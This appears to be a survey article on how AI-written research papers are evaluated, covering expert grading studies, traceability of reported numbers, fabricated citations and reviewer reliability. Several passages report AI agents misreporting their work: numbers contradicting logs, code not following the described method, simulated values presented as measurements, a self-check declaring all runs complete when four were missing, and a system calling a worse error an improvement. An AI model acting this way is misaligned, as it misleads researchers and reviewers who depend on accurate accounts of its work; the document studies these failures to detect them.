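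One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The other two papers fell short. The team's own reviewers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

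The successful paper tested whether adding a penalty during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar arithmetic operations, and reported that it didn't. The team examined the code and found that it had drawn the training and test examples from the same random source without removing duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

Such an overlap can hide a real improvement. If the network already answered all the repeated expressions correctly, and the penalty raised its accuracy on new ones by 10 percentage points, the measured gain would be only 0.43 × 10 = 4.3 points. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the method fails than the paper suggests.

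Neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint mentions the overlap. One reviewer praised the paper's baseline and comparisons but thought the penalty acted on the network's internal memory, when the code applied it to the representation of the inputs. The team had noted that the paper's unclear description was likely to cause this misunderstanding. The other reviewer chose a confidence rating meant for reviewers who quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

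An earlier version of the system produced a paper with a mistake visible in its text. Of the four datasets tested, error fell on three but rose from 0.090 to 0.093 on the fourth, which the system described as a "3.3% improvement". It then wrote in the conclusion that error had fallen on all the datasets. The main numbers matched the experimental logs, so the system's only mistake was in interpreting them.

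### Ten experts and twenty medical papers

In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated papers with published ones. Their system wrote five papers on grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The researchers added 15 papers by human authors, five from each of three conferences on medical imaging and bioinformatics, favoring highly cited work. They removed the original fonts and layouts, and ten experts rated the papers without knowing which were AI-generated. Each expert had published as a first author in the field for more than five years.

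The generated papers scored close to the published ones on most measures. The clearest gap was in coverage, or how comprehensive the experiments were. Generated papers averaged 3.44 out of 5 on this measure, compared with 3.68 for human-written ones. This comparison is better controlled than the workshop's because the experts rated both groups on the same scale, but the blinding may have been imperfect, since specialists could have recognised some of the highly cited papers.

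The greater weakness is that the experts were not asked to rate soundness. The other four dimensions were novelty, coherence, clarity and reproducibility, and "reproducibility" meant only that a paper described its methods in enough detail, so an expert could give full marks without rerunning anything. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system may simplify or degrade parts of a design in the code when the design is too demanding. If the manuscript still described the full design, it could be clear, coherent and detailed but wrong about what the system had tested.

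The AI-written papers' headline score of 4.60 out of ten came from an AI reviewing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, not from the experts. The tool gave the papers from MICCAI, the strongest of the three conferences, 4.86.

### Authors who already knew the problem

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose graders who had spent months on the same question as the agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, both submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credit for computing. An author of each original paper then graded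 the result as if reviewing for a top conference:

| Criterion | Personas | Data-shift detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **Overall** | **2 of 6** | **1 of 6** |

Both papers' overall scores are clear rejections. The paper with the better clarity score had the lower overall score, so a single number would be a poor substitute for separate scores.

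In the detector project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the personas project, David Africa objected that the data was limited and hand-picked, and that some choices seemed to have been made after the results were known.

The agents did much of the other work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the graders found their initial hypotheses reasonable. But they gave up on ambitious ideas after small tests, then responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. The first versions of the papers were inscrutable, so Kirgis and colleagues had to ask for a more accessible rewrite. Africa still found the final text dense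 and heavily hedged.

The two graders had real sources of bias. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both co-authored the study, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF also rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections. This gives the graders' verdict only modest support, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same one.

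### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | AI Scientist | Medical AI Scientist | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers graded | 3 | 5, all on one task | 2 |
| Human graders | Workshop reviewers | Ten specialists in the field | Authors of studies on the same questions |
| Did graders know which papers were AI-written? | No | No | Yes |
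| Standard | Workshop that accepted 70% | Published conference papers | Top conference |
| Result | One above the threshold | Close to published papers | Both rejected |

The venue explains much of the apparent conflict between the first and third studies. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of their papers was good enough for the main conference, so in both studies, people who applied the main-conference standard reached the same verdict. The workshop's theme also contributed to the difference. Both agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ended up with negative results, which a workshop on negative results might have welcomed, but the original authors thought these results left the research question unanswered.

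The agents that were judged more harshly were more than a year newer than the system that succeeded at the workshop, so newer models don't explain the difference.

People also selected the workshop papers carefully. The AI Scientist generated 161 ideas, and the team picked three. It then made 30 experimental attempts at those ideas, and the team kept one attempt per idea. These led to 37 drafts, which nobody edited. The team chose the final three after checking that the code ran, the experiments fitted the hypotheses and the formatting was correct.

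Yamada and colleagues reply that the system would have written the same three papers without this filtering, just along with many others. That is true, but because the three were selected from many, the workshop result is comparable to pass@k, not mean@k, and doesn't show how good a typical draft is. Kirgis and colleagues sent the authors one final paper for each question. They also filtered somewhat, leaving out two pilot runs, done with reasoning turned off, that they judged too weak to send.

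None of the studies tested enough papers to establish a success rate. At a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, three typical papers have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). Even if each paper had only a 30% chance of acceptance, the figure would be 66%. One success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%, and two rejections are compatible with any rate up to 84%. The detailed criticisms are more informative than these counts because they identify faults that other experts can check.

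Finally, the graders differed in what they knew. A workshop reviewer with a few hours usually reads the paper but not the code, and may never have worked on the question. Someone had to read the code to find the overlap between training and test data. Authors who have worked on a problem for months know which experiments would settle it and which shortcuts are tempting, so they are more likely to notice an unsound argument, but also to undervalue an unfamiliar approach.

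### Complex prose in two million preprints

Someone evaluating a single paper can read it closely, but editors who receive thousands need quick signs of quality, and good writing has long been one. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether good writing still indicates quality. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) that appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

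The researchers had to infer who had used AI. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. Detectors of this kind treat a new text as a mixture:

$$p(w)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{human}}(w)+\alpha\,p_{\text{AI}}(w),$$

where *p*(*w*) is the frequency of word *w* and α is the estimated share of AI-written text. Suppose a word makes up 2 in every 10,000 words of human abstracts and 12 in every 10,000 of the rewritten ones. If its frequency in a set of new abstracts is 5 in 10,000, α is (5 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 30%. The real method combines many words, and the researchers counted an abstract as AI-assisted if α exceeded a threshold.

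They measured the complexity of the writing, which is not quite the same as polish. Their measure is the negative of the Flesch reading ease score, a standard formula based on the lengths of sentences and words:

$$\text{reading ease}=206.8-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} .$$

On the Flesch reading ease scale, where lower scores mean harder text, "The groove lowered the drag" scores about 100. "The helical modification demonstrated considerable hydrodynamic resistance attenuation" scores about −129, though it adds almost no information.

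More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among preprints without detected AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted preprints. The pattern held on all three servers and for several other measures, including the use of promotional language. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern, so it doesn't depend only on which preprints had reached a journal by the end of the study.

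### What cheap prose does to a signal

Careful writing used to take time and knowledge of the subject, so it was indirect evidence that the authors had also been careful with their research. A language model removes most of that cost. Imagine 100 papers, half of them sound, and an editor who can see only whether they read well:

| | Sound papers that read well | Unsound papers that read well | Share of well-written papers that are sound |
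|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes effort | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 67% |
| AI polishes nearly everything | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 52% |

In the second case, the editor can learn almost nothing from good prose, because half of all the papers are sound anyway. Mathijs de Vaan, who co-led the preprint study, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that evaluators have more papers to assess, and that some of the weaker ones now "look really good on the outside".

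This example explains why the old signal would disappear, but not why it would reverse. One possible reason is that the complexity of AI-assisted papers partly reflects how much of the text the model wrote, and authors who hand over most of the writing may also have put less work into the research. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the pattern, and their data can't separate this explanation from others.

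Judging research by the quality of its prose was also unfair, because a researcher with sound results but weak English could look careless. AI help reduces that disadvantage. After authors started using AI, they posted 36% to 60% more preprints than comparable non-users, depending on the server. On bioRxiv, the increase was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the polished papers editors now receive are therefore good work that would previously have read badly.

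Publication is an imperfect measure of soundness. Many journals take a year or more to accept a paper, and the study counted only papers published by June 2024, although it controlled for the month of posting. Publication also depends on where authors submit and on whether reviewers find the topic important. If reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI, they may reject sound papers for their style, which would create the same reversal. Reviewers can also approve a flawed experiment, as they did with the AI Scientist's workshop paper.

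The detector analyzes only abstracts and probably misses papers whose authors thoroughly edited the model's text. The papers it flags may therefore come disproportionately from careless users, and the results may not apply to scientists who use AI carefully. The preprints also predate today's reasoning models and research agents.

### What reviewers and editors have seen since

If AI made weak papers look good, reviewers should rate their presentation higher than their content. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, provide figures that can test this. They used a similar word-frequency method on papers and reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who showed no sign of using AI themselves gave these average scores:

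| Paper | Overall | Presentation | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 5.12 | 2.61 | 2.35 | 2.59 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 2.23 |

The AI-assisted papers scored lower in every category, and the gap was almost as large for presentation (0.31) as for soundness (0.36). A reviewer who dislikes a paper may mark it down in every category, so the scores are not fully independent. The comparison doesn't show that AI use made the papers worse, since inexperienced authors may both rely more on AI and do weaker research.

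*More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because of lower-quality AI-generated text. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, treat this as part of an emerging crisis in peer review. Editors reject nearly 70% of manuscripts that relied heavily on AI before they reach reviewers, according to Newport's *Easy is Overrated*. Newport also quotes the journal's finding that submissions have become much harder to read, with reading ease down by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026.

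These experts were evidently unimpressed by AI prose, which tends to be grammatical but dense. "Fluent" is too generous a word for much AI-assisted writing, at least for readers who have to extract an argument from it. This doesn't show that they can detect unsound work when the writing is good. The medical papers came from a system with a component for improving the narrative, and they scored well for clarity.

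To isolate the effect of the writing, Baumann and colleagues revised the prose of 60 randomly chosen papers without changing the science, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports. The automated, mostly stylistic rewrite added no new experiments but raised the scores that AI reviewers gave the papers. Human experts might have been harder to sway.

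## Whether a paper's numbers and citations can be traced

Someone who has only a finished paper can't tell whether its numbers came from the experiments it describes. To find out, a reader has to follow each number back through the authors' files. A reported result is traceable if every link in this chain holds:

sentence → reported number → output file → code → stated method

Suppose a paper on a new equation solver contains the sentence "Over three runs of 400 steps, the mean error was 0.040." The output file lists errors of 0.031, 0.047 and 0.042, which average 0.040. The script that wrote the file runs the solver three times, and its settings specify 400 steps, so the whole chain holds. It could break in several ways:

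| The paper reports | The files show | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A mean error of 0.018 | No run or calculation gives 0.018 | Fabricated number |
| A mean error of 0.031 | 0.031 is the error of the first run alone | Real number, wrong claim |
| A mean error of 0.040 after 400 steps | The mean is 0.040, but the code ran 320 steps | Method that doesn't match the code |

Searching the output files for the reported number would catch only the fabricated number. Rerunning the code would also catch the wrong mean, but not the wrong number of steps, because the result would be 0.040 again. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a real case of this last kind, in which a generated paper's score was only about 3% above the rerun average, although the code contained none of the methods described in the text.

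A traceable number can still come from a bad experiment. In the invented paper on grooved cables, both drag coefficients could match their output files, but the engineers used a different grid for each cylinder.

### Into the Unknown

In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen papers, which gave Lee and colleagues 135 submissions to grade. They set three gates, and a submission had to meet every criterion to pass one:

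- Integrity: the numbers trace to the logs, the method matches the code, and the paper claims no work that the agent didn't do.
- Completeness: the submission includes all the required results and records.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the conditions for success set by the scientist who proposed it.

The agents received these conditions in advance and had no time limit. Even so, only 21 submissions passed the integrity gate: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. One submission, by Astra, was complete. No submission passed the sufficiency gate, so none passed all three gates.

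Among the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. Many errors remained because the agents checked their own work too leniently. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its script used only one setting. Its completion check took the list of experiments from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

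The all-or-nothing rule magnifies small differences between agents, as it did with SciCode's multi-step problems. If a submission has about 18 integrity criteria and failures are independent, an agent that meets each criterion 98% of the time has a 70% chance of passing the gate, and one that meets each 90% of the time has only a 15% chance. Astra met 97.8% of its criteria and Opus 5.5 met 90.4%, so this effect can account for much of the gap between Astra's 11 passes and Opus 5.5's 4. The rule doesn't explain why six agents had no passes, because they still had none when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria. Under that looser requirement, Astra passed 13 times and Sol and Opus 5.5 passed 9 times each.

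GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, four times, and a majority decided each criterion. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) also had Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions. Opus was more lenient, passing 12 where Astra had passed 6, but it also found the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's agents.

The human check hardly tested the integrity gate, because no question required the scientists to compare a paper's numbers with its logs. They read anonymous follow-ups to their own papers and commented on whether each had met its goal, on its major weaknesses and on its quality. The judge's verdicts agreed with all 41 comments about the goal and, where the rubric covered the point, with 83% of those about weaknesses.

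### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues made that comparison by hand for 256 numbers from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as a different result, and 6 did not appear at all. For example, one paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value belonged to the baseline. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was the standard deviation from a different experiment.

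Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents' unsupported numbers are mostly real but misattributed, and seldom invented. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

The conclusion is plausible, but the number of matches is weak evidence for it. Output files contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% still matched an entry. At that rate, 53 invented numbers would produce about 47 matches, which is what the researchers found. It is more informative to check what each number matched. If a reported fidelity matches the baseline's fidelity in the same experiment, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But one paper reported a figure of 1.57 for the extra quantum operations its method needed, and the only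 match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

Because a simple search accepts so many wrong numbers, the researchers built a program that also looks at context. It collects the words *C* around a number in the paper and the words *E* in the label of each matching entry, and it scores their overlap:

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}} .$$

The program certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583. An entropy of 0.8749 passed with a score of 0.38, because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

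The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. It did not certify about half of the traceable numbers, so a lack of certification is not a sign of error. An LLM given the same evidence accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the program's 7.

The program also ran on 99 complete submissions:

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Passed the integrity gate | Numbers certified |
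|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 14% |
| Six other agents | 54–67% | 0 of 15 each | 8–17% |

Astra's last figure covers only four submissions. Surprisingly, Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as Sol with the judge but resembled the weaker agents on certification. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5's headline numbers were right but many of its other numbers could not be traced. The judge had only two or three criteria per submission about tracing numbers, so it could have missed this.

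### Checking claims by running the code

A program that compares numbers with output files can't detect that the code behind those files did something else. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FabScore*, had a coding agent examine the code as well. The agent lists a paper's numerical results and figure labels as separate claims and looks for contradictions in the code and logs. If reading doesn't settle a claim, it runs the experiment. Across 144 AI-generated papers with 6,978 claims, the verdicts were:

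| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable, because code is missing or insufficient | 28.8% |
| Experiment fabrication: the code doesn't follow the described procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication: the number differs from the logs or a rerun | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication: the code doesn't use the described data | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the headline fabrication rate of 21.2%. "Fabrication" is a broad term here, since it includes honest mistakes in coding a formula. The cases closest to invention, in which hard-coded, simulated or mock values replaced a real experiment or dataset, make up about 8% of all claims. One script set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported the result, 85.5 ± 4.5%, as a measurement. Hard-coded results were much rarer in *Into the Unknown*, where the agents were newer and had explicit rules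 of conduct.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the agent reported in 30 of the papers, a precision of 98.6%. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many it missed, but they compared it with a second coding agent, which reported 337 fabrications in the same papers. The experts confirmed 270 of those. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the first found at most 53% of the fabrications (142 of 270). The true rate could therefore be well above 21.2%.

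At Agents4Science, a conference for work written mainly by AI, 59% of accepted papers and 81% of rejected papers contained at least one fabrication. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims, mostly after noticing contradictions in the text. The lowest fabrication rate under FabScore was 10% (three of 30 papers), for an automated research system called FARS. But *FARS* (2026) reports that an integrity audit in its own human reviews flagged problems in 39 of 140 papers (28%), so a low FabScore rate doesn't guarantee that papers are free of integrity problems.

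### Broken connections in the text

When the code isn't available, a reader can still look for gaps in the paper's own reasoning. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, built SciSlopBench, which pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same problem and with the same type of contribution. They scored each paper on six kinds of gap. For instance, if no other section refers to 4 of a paper's 10 sections, figures and tables, its cross-reference score is 0.4. The other measures look for:

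- sentences that mostly repeat earlier sections
- claims with nothing leading up to them
- citations that the text never relates to other work
- method diagrams cluttered with results or experimental details
- results tables without a concrete example anywhere in the paper.

Together, the measures identified the AI-written paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable the wording is, identified it in 68.7%.

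This success may partly reflect differences in quality rather than authorship, because all the human papers had been accepted at leading venues, while the AI papers included rejected submissions. The same measures also distinguish rejected from accepted papers at the ICLR conference in every year since 2017, including years well before language models could write a paper. The measures don't test whether a number is right, so the solver paper could report 0.031 as its mean error and still have no gaps of this kind.

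Oh and colleagues also found that the scores are easy to game. When they told a model which patterns to remove, it lowered the scores without repairing the reasoning. A harness that kept only edits supported by the experiment records worked better. The gap it left between AI and human papers was 63% smaller than the gap left by the best alternative.

### Does the cited source exist?

Tracing a citation takes fewer steps than tracing a number. The source has to exist and support the sentence that cites it. The largest audit of whether cited sources exist appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references with digital identifiers in biomedical papers. The team treated a reference as suspect if its identifier led to a different work and the cited title was missing from the major databases, then filtered out false alarms and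 validated the results by hand.

According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch had earlier reported that a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist.

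*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this audit with Zhao and colleagues' study of arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, which estimated that papers from 2025 contained about 147,000 hallucinated citations. The study measured how much the share of cited titles without a database match had risen since before language models were common. For example, if 3.0% had no match before and 3.3% have none now, it would estimate that 0.3% of citations are hallucinated. This method estimates a total but can't show which unmatched references are fake.

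The two studies' rates differ widely even for biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central in 2025, while the *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references, or 0.004% of those it checked. The audit's rate may be lower partly because it includes earlier years and omits references without an identifier, where fakes may be more common. The estimate may also be too high if it counts real sources that have become harder to match. Neither study proves that language models caused the increase, and Badalova and Mayr note that paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, are another possible source.

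Expert review doesn't reliably catch fake references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them (about 1%). Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classed 66 of the citations as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Another had a working identifier that opened a real paper with a different title and authors. A third had already appeared in an early version of someone else's paper, so fake references aren't always newly invented.

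### Why rare fakes need a very accurate detector

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing work. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the fabrication rate at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

The first audit read the references from PDF files. Spaces were lost, which joined identifiers to the words after them and broke the links. The program extracted no citations from 16 of the papers. It flagged 939 citations, none of which was fabricated. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

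A small error rate can swamp a rare event. Suppose a share π of all references is fake, and a detector flags a share *s* of the fakes and a share *f* of the real references. Then

$$\text{share flagged}=s\pi+f(1-\pi),\qquad \text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)} .$$

If no references are fake, a detector with a 17% false-alarm rate would still flag 17% of them as "phantom" citations.

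Badalova and Mayr tested five detectors on 104 references, of which 33 had problems and 71 were sound. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 sound references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, 20, but found only 18 of the problems. The table applies these rates, and three invented ones, to 10,000 references of which 14 are fake, close to İlter's corrected rate:

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Real references flagged | Flags that are correct |
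|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 51% | 14 | 5,063 | 0.3% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 28% | 8 | 2,813 | 0.3% |
| Invented, finds 95% of fakes | 1% | 13 | 100 | 12% |
| Invented, finds 95% of fakes | 0.1% | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Invented, finds 95% of fakes | 0.01% | 13 | 1 | 93% |

The test was small and included references with minor errors, so the first two rows are rough. But even if a detector wrongly flagged only one real reference in a hundred, about seven of every eight references it flagged would be real. Manual validation was essential to the *Lancet* audit because even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% across 97.1 million references would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications it reported.

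Better lookups won't catch every fabricated reference. Two of the 13 that İlter reports had a real paper's identifier but altered titles and authors, so checking that the identifier exists would have seemed to confirm them.

### Does the source support the claim?

A reference to a real paper can still be useless as evidence. *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, found that over 99% of the citations from current agents led to an existing page, but about 15.9% linked to the wrong paper. These citations come from agents' answers, not published articles, so the rate isn't directly comparable to those in the audits above. Still, the result shows that checking only whether a cited page exists can miss most of an agent's citation errors.

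Someone has to read the source to find a citation that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a paper-writing system in which one agent compares every citing sentence with the abstract of the cited work. The agent flagged every citation that the researchers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper. A sentence that cites the right paper but exaggerates its findings is harder to catch, especially if the relevant detail isn't in the abstract.

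The same system recalculates each number from the raw results whenever the text changes. Two people audited five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single agent. They found few wrong numbers, but some sentences claimed more than the study had tested. A sentence about "linear classifiers" is too broad if the study tested only logistic regression, which is one kind of linear classifier. The number in such a sentence can be traced to the code, but it doesn't support the sentence. Nguyen and Bagci then made the system list what each study had not tested. On the same papers, its checks caught four of the five overbroad sentences, up from three.

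## How reliable the graders are

Evaluators often support a grade by showing that a second grader gave the same one. This shows that the grading is consistent, but two graders can agree on a wrong grade.

### Agreement, chance and truth

Suppose two graders each decide whether 100 papers are sound. Each passes 70 papers, and they give the same verdict on 80:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
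|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Grader A fails** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Graders who passed 70% of the papers at random would also agree quite often. Both would pass a given paper with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree on 58% of the papers by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 42% the real graders achieved:

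$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx 0.52 .$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

This formula does not take into account which papers are sound. Suppose 15 of the 60 papers that both graders passed contain an error that only the code reveals. Both graders are wrong about all 15, but kappa is still 0.52. If they had judged every paper by its prose and had the same taste, kappa would be 1.

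If every paper is either sound or unsound, one of the two graders must be wrong about each of the 20 papers on which they differ, so at least 20 of their 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because both graders could also be wrong about papers on which they agree.

### Scientists rate the reviewers

Experts can disagree widely about the same paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers, they would have agreed on 75% of them, with a kappa of only 0.33. Matching one committee's verdicts is therefore weak evidence that an AI reviewer judges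 papers well.

Kim and colleagues examined individual criticisms instead. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists worked in the papers' subfields and rated three dimensions:

- Correctness: the problem exists in the paper, and the reviewer states it clearly.
- Significance: the problem matters, on a scale from 0 to 2.
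- Evidence: the reviewer gives enough support for the point.

The scientists rated significance only for correct criticisms, and evidence only for correct ones that were at least marginally significant. A criticism with the top rating on all three dimensions counted as "fully positive". Each scientist also chose the paper's best and worst human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
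|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more significant. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2's matched or beat the best human's on 49% of papers and the worst human's on 73%.

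The last column favors the AI reviewers because it shows the percentage of criticisms that were good rather than the number. Each AI reviewer could raise at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews contained almost nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it also encourages a reviewer to leave out weaker points, which raises the share of good ones. The scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 to criticisms by GPT-5.2. An author with only one review would therefore have received about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2.

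#### What a second AI reviewer adds

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, nearly the same share as for criticisms a human had also raised, though fewer were highly significant. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms a given human reviewer made, and a second human raised 26%. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in new points without much repetition.

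A panel of only AI reviewers would be more repetitive than a human panel. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two humans. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, because longer reviews have a smaller share of matching pairs even when they make identical points. If two reviews make the same four points, 25% of the pairs match, but if they make the same nine points, only 11% do. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers still overlapped nearly three times as much as the humans.

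These overlap figures depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, which decided whether two criticisms matched. It agreed with people on 93% of a test set, and the researchers corrected the totals for its known error rates.

#### How far the scientists agreed

A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two raters agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.28. Each called about 89% of the criticisms correct, so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance.

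Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which treats less of the agreement as luck when most items receive the same verdict. With π as the average share of criticisms rated correct, it puts chance agreement at

$$2\pi(1-\pi)=2\times0.89\times0.11\approx0.20$$

and gives a score of 0.82, which the researchers describe as almost perfect. This is too generous if the aim is to find the criticisms that are wrong. The published figures imply that both raters called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and that they disagreed about the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time.

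Random disagreement of this kind usually hides differences between groups instead of creating them, so the AI reviewers' lower correctness is probably real. Their lead in significance is less certain. The scientists agreed on significance in only 60% of cases, and knowing that a review came from an AI could have influenced their judgments. They could have recognized the AI reviews by their format, a claim followed by quotations, and the survey asked them to compare AI reviewers with human ones.

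#### Mistakes that specialists noticed

The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 comments, was that they had treated normal practice in a field as a flaw. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to repeat its analysis. The paper did leave some of this material out, but experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, normally keep it internal.

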